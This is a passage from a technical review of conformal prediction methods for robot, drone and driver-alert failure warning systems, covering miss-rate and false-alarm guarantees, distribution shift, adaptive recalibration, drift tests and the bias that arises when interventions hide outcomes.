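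Luo and colleagues found that 1.5/ε − 1 failures were enough for good results in practice, which is 29 failures for ε = 5%. (Their example mentions a 5% false *positive* rate, but ε in the formula is the permitted miss rate.) This rule of thumb reflects the scores they used. If the score curves for failures and safe cases are only one standard deviation apart, the false alarm rate at ε = 5% can't fall below 74%, however many failures are used.

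### Why very low miss rates force false alarms

When ε is below 1/(N+1), even a perfect score can't prevent false alarms. Proposition 2 of Luo and colleagues covers warning rules that use only the order of the scores. If such a rule has T recorded failures and guarantees a miss rate of at most ε for every distribution, then

false alarm rate ≥ 1 − (1+T)ε.

With 30 failures and ε = 1%, the false alarm rate is at least 1 − 31 × 0.01, or 69%. With 10 failures and ε = 5%, it is at least 45%. Once ε reaches 1/(T+1), where T is the number of failures, this lower bound is zero.

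The proof uses the number of recorded failures, out of T, that score higher than the new state. If the new state is a failure, this count is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to T. Any rule that isn't a permanent alarm has to stay silent for at least one of these counts. If it always stays silent at that count, it misses at least 1/(T+1) of failures. To miss fewer, it has to alert some of the time regardless of the score.

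Suppose the rule uses the score with probability γ and otherwise alerts automatically. Its miss rate is then at least γ/(T+1), so keeping the miss rate at or below ε requires γ to be at most (T+1)ε. The automatic alerts also go off in safe cases, so the false alarm rate is at least 1 − γ, and therefore at least 1 − (T+1)ε.

With 30 failures and ε = 1%, γ can be at most 31%. A system could therefore use the highest recorded score as its threshold in 31% of cases and alert regardless of the score in the other 69%. If the score separates failures from safe cases perfectly, this system has a false alarm rate of 69%. The standard rule doesn't randomise, so it would alert every time.

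Luo and colleagues conjecture that the same limit applies to all warning rules, including those that use the actual values of the scores. Whether this is true depends on what we assume about the failures.

The conjecture is true if the failures only have to be exchangeable. Any T+1 states could then all be failures that arrive in random order, and each would have a 1 in T+1 chance of being the new one. If a rule had a probability above (T+1)ε of giving no warning on one of these states when the other T were the past failures, its miss rate would exceed ε. This applies to any state, so the probability of no warning is at most (T+1)ε on every state, including safe ones.

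If the failures are also independent, the conjecture is false. Suppose an engineer picks a cut-off before seeing any failures. The system stays silent only if the new state scores above the cut-off and all 30 recorded failures score at or below it. If a fraction p of all failures score at or below the cut-off, the miss rate is

p³⁰(1 − p),

which never exceeds 1.2%. If the cut-off happens to separate failures from safe cases perfectly, there are no false alarms at all, whereas the formula would require at least 63%.

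If even one recorded failure scores above the cut-off, the system alerts on everything, so this approach helps only an engineer who can guess in advance where the failure scores end. The approach also means that the lowest usable miss rate of 1/(N+1) does not apply to every warning system. It applies to rules that use only the order of the scores, and to every rule if the failures are assumed only to be exchangeable.

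### A robot gripper with better and worse scores

Luo and colleagues used a simulated robot gripper to test the effect of a poor score. A failure was an attempt that didn't pick up and move the object successfully. The score came from an existing neural network, GQ-CNN, which uses the object's shape and a proposed grasp to estimate the probability of success. They took attempts that the network had not trained on, split them randomly into calibration and test halves, and averaged the results over 100 splits.

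| ε | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 11% |
| 10% | 10% | 4% |

If one grasp in ten fails, in 1,000 grasps the first setting catches 95 failures and raises 99 false alarms, while the second catches 90 failures and raises 36 false alarms. The second setting therefore misses five more failures but raises 63 fewer false alarms. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how harmful a dropped object is compared with an unnecessary stop.

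The researchers then made the score worse on purpose by mixing the network's estimate with random numbers, first with 25% noise and then with 50%. The miss rate stayed within its bound both times, while the false alarm rate rose with the amount of noise.

Finally, they replaced the score with a random number between 0 and 1. The miss-rate bound still held, but the false alarm rate was between 90% and 95%. Random scores have the same distribution for safe and failed grasps, so the system alerts equally often on both. The first row of the bell-curve table gives the same figures for ε = 10% and 5%.

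With the same calibration method, the driver-alert experiment on nuScenes had a false alarm rate well below 1%. The results differ because of the scores and the data, and an engineer cannot predict the difference from the miss-rate guarantee.

### A drone among unknown obstacles

Feldman and colleagues counted a safe flight as a false alarm if the system alerted at any point during it, which is a stricter test than a single grasp. If a system alerted on 0.1% of safe states, independently each time, a safe flight with 200 checks would have an 18% chance of a false alarm. Alerts in real flights tend to cluster, so the chance is usually lower than that.

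To measure false alarms in their obstacle simulation, the researchers repeated the experiment 20 times. Each time, they collected 25 crashes and the safe flights that occurred while they did so, then tested the resulting warning system on 500 flights.

The nearest-neighbour score gave fewer false alarms at every ε when it subtracted the distance to the nearest safe state from the distance to the nearest failure than when it used either distance alone. All three versions kept the share of unwarned crashes within the bound εβ.

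They also compared this score with random forests, support vector machines and neural networks. The researchers trained each classifier with and without *class balancing*, which gives the few failures as much total weight in training as the many safe states. Without balancing, a classifier can do well in training by labeling almost every state safe.

Training a classifier in the usual way does not guarantee a particular miss rate. Getting a guarantee required splitting the failures into 15 for training each classifier and 10 for calibrating it. The nearest-neighbour method, which needs no split, outperformed every calibrated classifier except the class-balanced random forest, which did about as well.

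This result supports reusing the failures, but it doesn't show that nearest neighbours are the better detector. The random forest did as well with 15 training failures as the nearest-neighbour method did with 25, so it might have done better with the same amount of data. With the jackknife+, each forest could train on 24 failures and still keep a miss-rate bound, but the comparison didn't include it. Feldman and colleagues say their method won't always beat standard classifiers. They recommend it because it is simple, needs no tuning and produces a failure region that an engineer can draw.

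### Choosing how to compare camera images

For the drone that flies through a gate, Feldman and colleagues tried four ways of converting a camera image into a shorter list of numbers. They averaged the results over 20 random splits, each with 30 failed and 100 safe flights for building the system and the rest for testing:

| Conversion | How it works | Time per image | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
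| Principal component analysis (PCA) | keeps the directions in which the images vary most | 4.9 ms | among the fewest |
| Kernel PCA | does the same but can also follow curved patterns | 23.8 ms | among the fewest |
| Autoencoder | a neural network learns to compress and rebuild the images | 0.4 ms | more |
| CLIP | an existing image model, used without further training | 3.0 ms | more |

All four methods had an average miss rate below ε. The two older, simpler methods gave the fewest false alarms, and the researchers suggest that more flexible models need more than 100 flights to train on. CLIP needed no training on the flights, but its general-purpose image descriptions were less useful than descriptions fitted to this room.

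The ranking might change in another room or with more flights. Each test set had only 55 safe flights, so one false alarm changed the measured rate by 1.8 percentage points, and all 20 splits reused the same 200 flights. The choice of input also mattered in the flight-testing study, where forecasts gave fewer false alarms than raw readings.

### Calibrating on successful runs

Many robot projects have plenty of successful runs and few or no recorded failures. Engineers can then calibrate on the successes, as designers of anomaly detectors usually do. This guarantees that at most a fraction α of successful runs trigger an alert, but it does not limit the miss rate.

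The two kinds of calibration fail in opposite ways when the score is useless:

| Calibration data | Guarantee at 5% | Result with a random score |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | at most 5% of failures missed | alerts in about 95% of successful runs |
| Successful runs | alerts in at most 5% of successful runs | misses about 95% of failures |

A bad score is easier to notice when the system is calibrated on failures, because it then raises so many false alarms that users will notice on the first day. If the system is calibrated on successes, it gives few warnings, and users may not find out that it is useless until something breaks.

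### FAIL-Detect

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes FAIL-Detect, a failure detector for robots that learn tasks by imitating human demonstrations. The detector learns only from successes. The researchers argue that such robots fail in too many ways to collect examples of every kind. For instance, in one simple task, the robot sometimes dropped a square nut too early or too late, and sometimes left it tilted on its peg.

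The scores in FAIL-Detect work the other way round, so a *high* score suggests a failure. The alarm threshold changes over the course of a run, because a score that is normal while the robot reaches for an object may be abnormal once it has picked the object up. To set the threshold, the researchers divide the successful calibration runs into two groups:

1. They compute the average score at each time step in the first group.
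2. For each run in the second group, they find the largest amount by which its score ever exceeds this average, relative to a scale that can vary over time.
3. They choose a width that covers 95% of these largest excesses, and the system alerts when a score rises above the average by more than this width.

(The formula printed in the paper subtracts the score from the average instead of the reverse, which seems to be a slip, since it would measure how far scores fall *below* the average.)

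Each run contributes one number, its largest excess, so the ranking argument covers the whole run. A new successful run therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever setting off the alarm. The chance of missing a failure has no corresponding bound.

Xu and colleagues tested nine scores on four simulated tasks and two real tasks, in which two-armed robots folded a towel and cleaned up a spill. They report *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. The best score in each case averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robots.

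If the false alarm rate were exactly 5%, a balanced accuracy of 76% would mean that the system missed 43% of failures. The actual rates of false alarms and misses varied from task to task. These averages also use the best score in each case, picked after the test results were known, so an engineer who has to choose a score beforehand should expect somewhat worse results.

The most consistent score was logpZO, a new one that estimates how unusual the current images and robot readings would be in a successful run. It was among the top three in 11 of 16 accuracy comparisons in simulation and took 0.03 to 0.04 seconds per step. STAC, an earlier method, took 1.45 seconds because it generates 256 possible action plans at each step and checks how much they change from one step to the next.

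In some of the tests on real robots, the false alarm guarantee is weaker than the 5% setting. A 5% guarantee needs at least 19 successful runs to set the width of the band, and these tests used only 12 to 18. With 12 runs, the lowest false alarm rate that any finite width can guarantee is 1/13, or 7.7%.

The guarantee also requires new successful runs to resemble the recorded ones. When the researchers changed the starting scene, for example by crumpling the towel, the robot could still succeed, but it often moved slowly or jerkily. With a threshold set using ordinary runs, the system at times flagged nearly all of these successes as failures. Calibrating on successes from the changed scene helped, but this requires recording more successful runs for each new scene.

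### SAFE

A detector trained on failures may still have no bound on misses. *SAFE* (2025) presents a failure detector for vision-language-action models, which are robot controllers that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. The detector is meant to work on tasks it has never seen. The researchers noticed that a controller's internal activity looks similar in failed runs of quite different tasks. They trained a small neural network on successful and failed runs to turn this activity into a failure score.

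The threshold, however, is based only on successful runs and uses the same kind of time-varying band as FAIL-Detect. The guarantee therefore limits false alarms, and the failed runs improve the score but don't contribute to any bound.

The main measure in the tests is the *area under the ROC curve* (AUC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing gives 50%. The averages over four combinations of controller and simulated benchmark were:

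| Detector | AUC on tasks seen in training | AUC on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE with a simple network | 81.4% | 78.0% |
| SAFE with a network that has memory | 82.3% | 77.0% |
| Nearest-neighbour distances | 81.3% | 73.9% |
| logpZO, adapted to learn from failures too | 79.7% | 71.0% |

The nearest-neighbour detector in the third row compares the distance to recorded failures with the distance to recorded successes, much like the score that Feldman and colleagues use for their drones. The detector nearly matched SAFE on familiar tasks but fell about four points behind on new ones.

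An AUC of 78% is well above chance but too low for a system that has to catch nearly every failure. If the scores for failures and successful runs followed bell curves of equal width, their averages would be about 1.1 standard deviations apart. Limiting false alarms to 5% would then leave 71% of failures undetected, and limiting misses to 5% would cause false alarms in 71% of successful runs. Real scores don't follow bell curves exactly, but the example shows that such a detector is far from keeping both error rates low.

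Even the false alarm rate has no guarantee for unseen tasks, because the threshold comes from successful runs of familiar tasks, and successful runs of a new task are not exchangeable with them. The guarantee is also weaker for familiar tasks, because the researchers used the calibration runs to choose settings such as how to combine the controller's internal signals.

The same data could have supported a bound on misses. In the real-robot experiments, the researchers collected 30 successful and 30 failed runs for each of 13 tasks. An engineer could set aside some failed runs, find how far each one's score rises above a fixed curve, and set the alarm threshold low enough to catch a fraction 1−ε of them. This would require knowing which runs failed, but not when they failed. However, the alert might come only at the end of a run, and the bound would apply only to familiar tasks.

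### Filtering out harmless alerts

A second check after the threshold can also reduce false alarms. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) describes FIDeL, a detector that compares what a robot sees with stored expert demonstrations and uses conformal prediction to decide when the difference is abnormal. A vision-language model then dismisses anomalies, such as changes in the scene, that don't threaten the task.

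A filter of this kind can only remove alerts, so any bound on false alarms from the first stage still holds for the two stages together. But every alert for a real failure that it removes adds to the miss rate. Putting the same filter behind a threshold calibrated on failures would therefore break the miss-rate bound.

An engineer can avoid this by calibrating the two stages as one. The engineer assigns the highest possible score to any state the filter would dismiss and leaves the other scores unchanged. Setting the threshold from the recorded failures by the usual rule then restores the bound. If the filter dismisses more of the recorded failures than ε allows, the threshold rises to the maximum and the system alerts on everything.

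### Limiting both errors

With records of both failures and safe cases, an engineer can calculate two thresholds, one to limit the miss rate and one to limit the false alarm rate. In the driver-alert example, a low forecast distance suggests danger, and the 25 recorded failures gave a threshold of 9.4 metres for a miss rate of at most 10%. Suppose the safe cases give a second threshold of 6 metres, and alerting only below this distance keeps the false alarm rate at or below 5%.

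The system then alerts when the forecast is below 6 metres and stays silent when it is above 9.4 metres. A forecast between the two is compatible with both a failure and a safe drive. Alerting in this range keeps the bound on misses but loses the one on false alarms, while staying silent loses the bound on misses. The system could also show a third signal, "unsure", which would keep both bounds in the limited sense that at most 10% of failures would get an all-clear and at most 5% of safe drives would get a full alert.

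The third signal is useful only if it is rare. For the bell curves with an AUC of 78% and limits of 5% on both errors, about two thirds of both the failed runs and the successful runs would fall in the unsure range. This range would disappear if the curves' averages were 3.3 standard deviations apart, which corresponds to an AUC of about 99%.

Sometimes the order of the thresholds is reversed, for example if the safe cases give 12 metres instead of 6. Any threshold between 9.4 and 12 metres then appears to satisfy both limits. But the marginal guarantees hold on average over all possible calibration data sets, including those in which the thresholds aren't reversed. If an engineer installs the system only after seeing a favourable result, the guarantees no longer apply, because the engineer has selected a favourable data set.

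High-confidence guarantees solve this problem. The engineer allows each threshold a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so both are right with at least 95% confidence, whatever the engineer decides after seeing them. Limiting both errors to 5% in this way requires at least 72 independent failures and 72 independent successful runs. With exactly 72 of each, every recorded failure must score lower than every recorded success. With larger data sets, the scores can overlap somewhat.

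Even with limits on both the miss rate and the false alarm rate, an operator can't tell how likely an alert is to be right. *SAFE* describes an alert as declaring a failure with "nominal confidence 1−α", but α is the chance of an alert in a successful run, not the chance that an alert is false. If 1% of runs fail and both error rates are exactly 5%, then in 10,000 runs the system catches 95 of the 100 failures and raises 495 false alarms, so 84% of its alerts are false.

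## Changed conditions and the effects of acting on warnings

The miss-rate bound assumes that future failures arise in the same way as the recorded ones. But engineers retrain controllers, move robots to new rooms and act on the alerts. The bound still holds after some of these changes, but after others the system can miss every failure.

### A change in the failures, not just in the conditions

The miss rate depends only on the distribution of error states, which Feldman and colleagues call F. Suppose a drone that sometimes crashes into pillars now starts its flights farther from them. If it still hits the pillars at the same places, speeds and angles, F and the miss rate stay the same, even if crashes become more or less frequent. A heavier battery that makes the drone hit the pillars lower does change F.

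The *total variation distance* d measures how much the distribution has changed. It is the largest difference between the old and new probabilities of any one set of states. For example, if 30% of the old failures and 40% of the new ones happen in the left half of the room, d is at least 0.1. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

Theorem VIII.1 of Feldman and colleagues limits the lost coverage:

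Pr(the next error state lies in C(ε)) ≥ 1 − ε − N/(N+1) × (2d − d²).

The paper misprints the inequality as "at most", but its proof gives "at least". With 25 recorded failures, ε = 5% and d = 0.1, the loss is at most 25/26 × 0.19, or 18.3 percentage points, so the miss rate may reach about 23%.

The formula comes from *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022), which measures how much the data change when the new failure swaps places with a recorded one. We can pair draws from the old and new distributions so that they agree with probability 1 − d. A swap affects two places, and the draws agree in both with probability (1 − d)², so the swap makes a difference with probability at most 2d − d². The factor N/(N+1) appears because one of the N+1 possible swaps exchanges the new failure with itself.

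A simpler argument gives a tighter bound here. The engineer fixes the failure region before the new failure occurs, and the new failure is independent of it. By the definition of d, the probability that the new failure lands in a fixed region can fall by at most d. The miss rate is therefore at most ε + d, which is 15% in the example instead of 23%. *C-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training language models, uses a bound of this kind. Barber and colleagues' theorem gives a looser bound here because it also covers recorded failures that depend on one another.

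Both bounds describe the worst case, and a change in the failures can also lower the miss rate. The bounds are hard to apply because d is rarely known. Estimating it for a nine-dimensional drone state would require many examples of failures from the new conditions, and an engineer who had those could use them to recalibrate instead.

It is more practical to choose a score that does not depend on whatever is likely to change. If the score uses only the drone's position, a change in its speed at the moment of failure does not affect the miss rate. Feldman and colleagues note that leaving out information never increases d. But if speed helps distinguish failures from safe flights, leaving it out causes more false alarms.

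### Recorded and unrecorded types of failure

Feldman and colleagues tested how warnings perform when the mix of failures changes. Their simulated drone flew among four pillars and tended to hit the upper ones if it started in the upper half of the room and the lower ones if it started in the lower half. They built warning systems from 25 crashes with ε = 5%, starting 0%, 25% or 50% of the flights in the upper half. They then varied this share from 0% to 100% in the test flights, using 100 flights and 10 repetitions for each combination.

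| Upper-half starts in the recorded data | Miss rate as the share changed in testing |
|---|---|
| 50% | stayed near 5% |
| 25% | stayed near 5% |
| 0% | rose steeply with the share of upper-half starts |

The paper also shows that d is at most half the sum of the changes in each crash type's share. If the share of upper-half crashes goes from 25% to 100%, d can be as high as 0.75, and Theorem VIII.1 then allows a miss rate of 95%. The measured miss rate stayed near 5% because the failure region covered both types of crash, and therefore any mix of them.

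The earlier limit on types of failure that a system often misses is much tighter. It caps the average miss rate for a type at ε/w, where w is the type's share of the recorded distribution. If ε is 5% and a type has a 25% share, the cap is 20%, even if every future failure is of that type. The limit does not cover types with no share of the recorded distribution.

Feldman and colleagues describe Theorem VIII.1 as fairly tight for the system with no upper-half starts. It can't be tight in every case, because when half of the crashes are of the new type, the theorem limits the miss rate to 77%, while the simpler bound limits it to 55%.

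### Weighting the recorded failures

Weighted conformal prediction corrects for a known change by giving more weight to recorded failures that have become more common. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* weights each case by its *likelihood ratio*, which is its probability under the new distribution divided by its probability under the old one.

Suppose a driver-alert system has 40 recorded failures, 30 in dry weather and 10 in rain, and half of next season's failures will occur in rain. If the recorded shares match the old distribution, each dry failure has a weight of 0.5/0.75, or 0.67, and each rain failure a weight of 0.5/0.25, or 2. The weights of the recorded failures add up to 40.

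The new state also has a weight, which is counted as lying above every recorded score. For a new state in rain, the total weight is 42. With ε = 10%, at most 4.2 of this can lie above the threshold. The new state accounts for 2, so the recorded failures above the threshold can have a combined weight of at most 2.2, which allows one rain failure or three dry ones. In dry weather, the same calculation allows a combined weight of 3.4. The alarm threshold therefore depends on the weather, although the guarantee covers only the average over the new mix.

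Unequal weights make the data less informative. By a common rule of thumb, the effective number of failures is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, which is 30 in this example instead of 40.

The original paper tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with a target coverage of 90%. The researchers changed the mix of test cases by a known formula and repeated the test 5,000 times. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 82.2% of the cases on average, and the weighted version covered 90.8%. Coverage varied more between trials with weighting, which is consistent with the smaller effective sample.

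Outside such tests, someone has to estimate the likelihood ratios. This usually takes many new cases, but they don't have to be labelled. A warning system needs the ratio for *failures*, which are scarce. However, if each state leads to failure as often as before, the ratio for failures is proportional to the ratio for all states. The constant of proportionality cancels out of the weights, so unlabelled runs are enough. If a new fault makes previously harmless states dangerous, this shortcut gives the wrong weights.

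Weighting can't correct for a type of failure that nobody has recorded. The likelihood ratio for such a failure is infinite, so the new state gets all the weight and the correct response is always to alert. An estimate of the ratio based on the old data would probably not show this.

Barber and colleagues use weights that the engineer fixes in advance, for example by giving each failure 90% of the weight of the one after it. This requires no likelihood ratios, and the usual guarantee still holds if nothing has changed. If the failures have changed, the loss of coverage depends mostly on the recent ones, which are probably the most similar to the new one. But in this example the weights of the recorded failures never add up to more than 9, while the new failure has a weight of 1, so the system always alerts if ε is below 10%, however many failures the engineer records.

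### Adjusting the threshold after each failure

*Adaptive conformal inference* doesn't need to know how conditions have changed. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the working error rate after every outcome. For a warning system, the rule after failure number t would be

εₜ₊₁ = εₜ + γ(ε − missₜ),

where missₜ is 1 if the system missed the failure and 0 if it caught it, and γ is a step size. With a target of 5%, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.95γ and a catch raises it by 0.05γ. One miss therefore has the same effect as 19 catches. If the working rate drops below zero, the system alerts all the time until enough catches raise it again.

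After T failures, the share of misses differs from ε by at most

(max(ε₁, 1 − ε₁) + γ)/(Tγ),

whatever the data are like. The proof is short. The working rate can never leave the range from −γ to 1 + γ, so the upward and downward steps must nearly balance.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on daily stock prices, where every trading day provides feedback. For Fannie Mae, a US mortgage company, intervals with a fixed error rate lost coverage during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive ones stayed close to the 90% target. The paper plots four of the 12 stocks tested, chosen because the fixed version clearly failed on them. The adaptive version did well on all 12.

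Failures are much rarer than trading days, so they provide feedback less often. With a 5% target and γ = 0.005, the step size in those tests, the average miss rate is guaranteed to be within five percentage points of the target only after 3,820 failures. A step size of 0.05 reduces this to 400. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) notes that larger steps can make the intervals oscillate and lists several later methods that address this problem.

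The guarantee also covers only the long-run average miss rate. A system that misses 20 of 400 failures meets a 5% target even if all 20 misses occur in the week after a software update.

### Tests that detect drift

An engineer can also monitor for change and recalibrate when it appears. Feldman and colleagues suggest tracking the conformal p-value of each new failure. If the failures are exchangeable and the system breaks ties at random, these p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. A low p-value means the new failure scored higher than most earlier ones, so a run of low values suggests the miss rate is rising.

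A *conformal test martingale* tests for changed conditions through a betting game. The gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets on each p-value at fair odds. For example, the money could grow by half when the p-value is at most 0.5 and shrink by half otherwise. If nothing has changed, the gambler can't expect to gain, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. If every new failure has a p-value below 0.5, the gambler reaches 20 units after eight failures. The engineer can check the result after every failure and stop at any time. *WATCH* (2025) extends the test to weighted conformal prediction.

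These tests can overlook a real change. Each p-value usually comes from ranking a new score among all scores so far, so scores from after the change soon make up much of the comparison group and look normal. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) describes a remedy that compares every new score with a fixed reference set and includes a penalty for the set's limited size.

The opposite problem is that the tests can react to any change, including harmless ones, yet they can also miss harmful changes. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) simulated changes in the mix of classes. When the change was present from the start, the martingales didn't grow, because the data were exchangeable with one another. When the change came later, only a small fraction of the martingales detected a change that lowered a classifier's accuracy by more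 than 10%.

### Steering around the failure region

An engineer who has a map of where failures happen will naturally want to make the robot avoid those places. If the robot never enters them, every remaining failure happens elsewhere, without an alert. The miss rate is then 100%, even if the robot fails less often than before.

For ε = 5%, the region contained about 95% of the old failures, but it contains none of the new ones. The total variation distance d between the old and new failure distributions is therefore about 0.95 or more, and a bound that allows for a change this large is useless.

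Feldman and colleagues tested several ways of using the region to improve the simulated drone from their obstacle test, whose controller planned 20 steps ahead. They recorded 25 crashes, set ε to 10% and flew 50 flights with each modified controller:

| Controller | How it uses the crash data | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | not at all | 52% |
| Constrained | a heavy penalty keeps its plans out of the failure region | 32% |
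| Penalised | a lighter penalty allows it to enter at a cost | 30% |
| Safety critic | a learned model predicts the risk, and the controller minimises it when it exceeds ε | 50% |
| Backup | an alert triggers a return to a recorded safe flight | 14% |

The constrained controller crashed in 32% of flights. It would have crashed in at most about 5.2% if avoiding the failure region had prevented every crash inside it and caused no new ones. The drone sometimes curved away from an obstacle but hit its corner, at a point outside the failure region. The difference between 32% and 30% is a single crash, which is too small to show which penalty is better.

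The researchers suspect that the safety critic failed for a related reason. It searched for actions with a low predicted risk and may have found some that were unlike any in its training data and whose predicted risk was wrong. The method was designed for several hundred recorded failures and further practice, but here it had 25 failures and no practice.

### A backup controller triggered by alerts

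The backup system leaves the original controller in charge until that controller's planned path enters the failure region. The backup system then finds the nearest recorded safe flight that never entered the region and steers the drone towards that flight while avoiding the region. The original controller takes over again once the drone is close to the safe flight and the time of the predicted danger has passed, or when a time limit runs out.

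Until the first alert, the drone flies exactly as it did when the researchers recorded the failures, so the distribution of states is unchanged and the warning system remains calibrated. The probability that the drone crashes before any alert is therefore still at most εβ, where β is the original crash rate. This bound is 10% × 52%, or 5.2%.

The total crash rate also includes crashes that happen after an alert, and no theorem bounds how often these occur. The backup controller may get the alert too late, or there may be no safe flight close enough to join. The original controller may also resume from a state it would never have reached by itself. Feldman and colleagues therefore call εβ a heuristic bound for the modified controller, because the bound assumes nearly all crashes result from missed alerts.

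The 14% crash rate, seven crashes in 50 flights, shows that this assumption can fail. If the true rate were 5.2%, seven or more crashes would occur only about 1.4% of the time. The unmodified controller's errors may have been unusually hard to cover with this set of 25 crashes. In a larger test with 20 sets of crashes and 500 flights for each of ten values of ε, the backup system's crash rate was approximately εβ. The other three methods improved little or not at all as ε decreased.

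The researchers then flew a real drone 30 times in a furnished room, using the failure region from the 52 simulated flights that one researcher had flagged as unsafe. They flew five times from each of two starting places to each of three goals. They used a controller that already avoided obstacles to some extent, because without this the drone almost always collided in simulation, leaving no safe flights to return to.

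The real drone flew higher above the table than the original controller did in simulation. It also didn't get stuck near the gate or go through the ladder. Its p-values occasionally exceeded ε, which never happened with the modified controller in simulation. In one flight, the p-value spiked as the drone headed for the middle of the ladder, but the drone then moved right and avoided it. The researchers attribute such differences to imperfect modelling of the real drone.

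These flights show that the method can run on real hardware and change a drone's behaviour in the intended way. They are too few to confirm the target of 5% unsafe flights, because even 30 independent flights without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5% at 95% confidence. They were also compared with simulated flights of the original controller, not real ones.

### Guarantees for a changing controller

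Several recent papers try to preserve a guarantee when the controller changes. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) considers a robot whose behaviour affects how others around it move. After each update, it enlarges the robot's safety margin by the size of the change in the controller, multiplied by a bound on how strongly such a change can affect the score. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) also adds an offset to the old threshold. The guarantee then still holds after the update, but this approach requires knowing how sensitive the scores are to the controller. If a small change can send the drone round the other side of a pillar, the margin may have to be very large.

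In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) use the fact that an agent knows how its own behaviour will change. They start with a safe policy and a more ambitious one, which both choose actions at random with known probabilities. The likelihood ratio of an action is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, so nobody has to estimate it from data. If no action becomes more than twice as likely, the expected rate of safety violations can at most double.

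The method uses data from the safe policy to choose a cap on this ratio. It starts with a low cap and raises it only while the estimated risk stays within the user's limit. Simply choosing the least cautious policy that looks safe would break the guarantee, because it would favour policies whose estimated risk is too low by chance.

This approach would be difficult to apply to the drone. A controller that always picks the action it calculates to be best gives every other action a probability of zero, so the ratio is infinite if a new controller picks a different action. Ratios also multiply over a run. If each of 200 actions becomes 1% more likely, the whole sequence becomes about seven times as likely. Prinster and colleagues tested their method on medical question answering and molecular design, among other tasks, and they assume the environment doesn't change. *High Probability Risk Control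 for Online Policy Learning* (2026) adds that their guarantee is only marginal.

People also change their behavior in response to a warning system. A driver who trusts the alarm may watch the road less closely and get into different kinds of danger, even if the software stays the same. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) studies predictors that change the data in this way. It assumes that developers retrain the predictor until both it and the data stabilize, and it examines what coverage conformal prediction can guarantee at that point. It finds that the feedback increases the amount of data needed for a given accuracy. A guarantee of this kind doesn't protect drivers who use the system before it stabilizes.

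### Missing outcomes after an intervention

When a driver brakes after an alert and no collision follows, nobody learns whether there would have been one if the driver hadn't braked. The original guarantee can still hold, because Luo and colleagues define an unsafe situation by what would happen without a warning. But engineers can no longer check the guarantee, and the missing outcomes bias any update to the system.

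If drivers respond to every alert and always prevent the failure, the only failures that anyone observes are the ones that the system missed. This affects each way of adapting to change:

- *Recalibration.* Suppose failure scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the threshold is 0.9. Every newly observed failure scores above 0.9. Adding 25 of them to 25 original failures raises the threshold for ε = 10% to about 0.98, which causes more false alarms although nothing has changed.
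- *Adaptive conformal inference.* Every observed failure is a miss, so the working error rate keeps falling until the system alerts all the time.
- *Drift tests.* The observed failures all have low p-values, so the test soon signals a change that hasn't happened.

Counting every alert as a caught failure creates the opposite problem by making the miss rate look too low. Suppose only one alert in ten is justified, and adaptive conformal inference settles at 50 misses and 950 alerts. The system appears to miss 50 of 1,000 failures, or 5%. But only 95 of the alerts were for real failures, so the true miss rate is 50 of 145, or 34%.

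*Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging* (2026) argues that adaptive conformal methods don't detect this kind of selection bias, because the errors they track come from the biased data.

Medical statistics has a similar problem, since a doctor sees what happens to a patient with or without a treatment, but never both. Nguyen, Barber and colleagues explain in *Preface to ‘Advancing uncertainty quantification in Artificial Intelligence systems using Conformal Prediction’* that weighted conformal prediction can use untreated patients to predict what would have happened to treated ones. This requires some untreated patients who resemble the treated ones. If drivers act on every alert, there are no comparable cases without an intervention, and no choice of weights can replace them.

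*Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) addresses partly missing feedback, where the algorithm receives the true label only if its prediction set contains that label. A warning system has nearly the reverse problem, because it observes the outcome only when it doesn't alert.

*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) considers a harder case in which the system gets no feedback on its predictions. In each round, it either makes a prediction or requests the correct label. It makes these requests at random, which keeps the sample of labels unbiased, and uses each label to calculate how every possible threshold would have performed. Over T rounds, it requests labels in a fraction T^(−1/3) of them on average, or 10% of 1,000 rounds and 1% of a million. Its expected coverage falls short of the target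 by an amount that shrinks at the same rate as this fraction.

Skalse and colleagues use the example of a cheap monitor for a language model that can pass a difficult case to a person or a stronger model. Asking for a label is harmless there, but for a driver-alert system it could mean withholding an alert to see whether the car crashes. Requesting labels at random also reveals few failures. If 5% of 1,000 runs fail, labeling 100 of them at random reveals about five failures. Their guarantee also covers all rounds together, so it doesn't limit the miss rate among failures.

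Deliberately ignoring a random share of alerts is more reasonable when failures do little harm, for example when a robot arm might drop a plastic block. If the robot ignores one alert in ten, engineers can count each failure that follows an ignored alert as ten that would have happened without interventions. For cars and drones, engineers can use a simulator to run the same situation twice, once with the intervention and once without. The second run shows what would have happened without the intervention, provided that the simulated machine fails in the same way as the real one.
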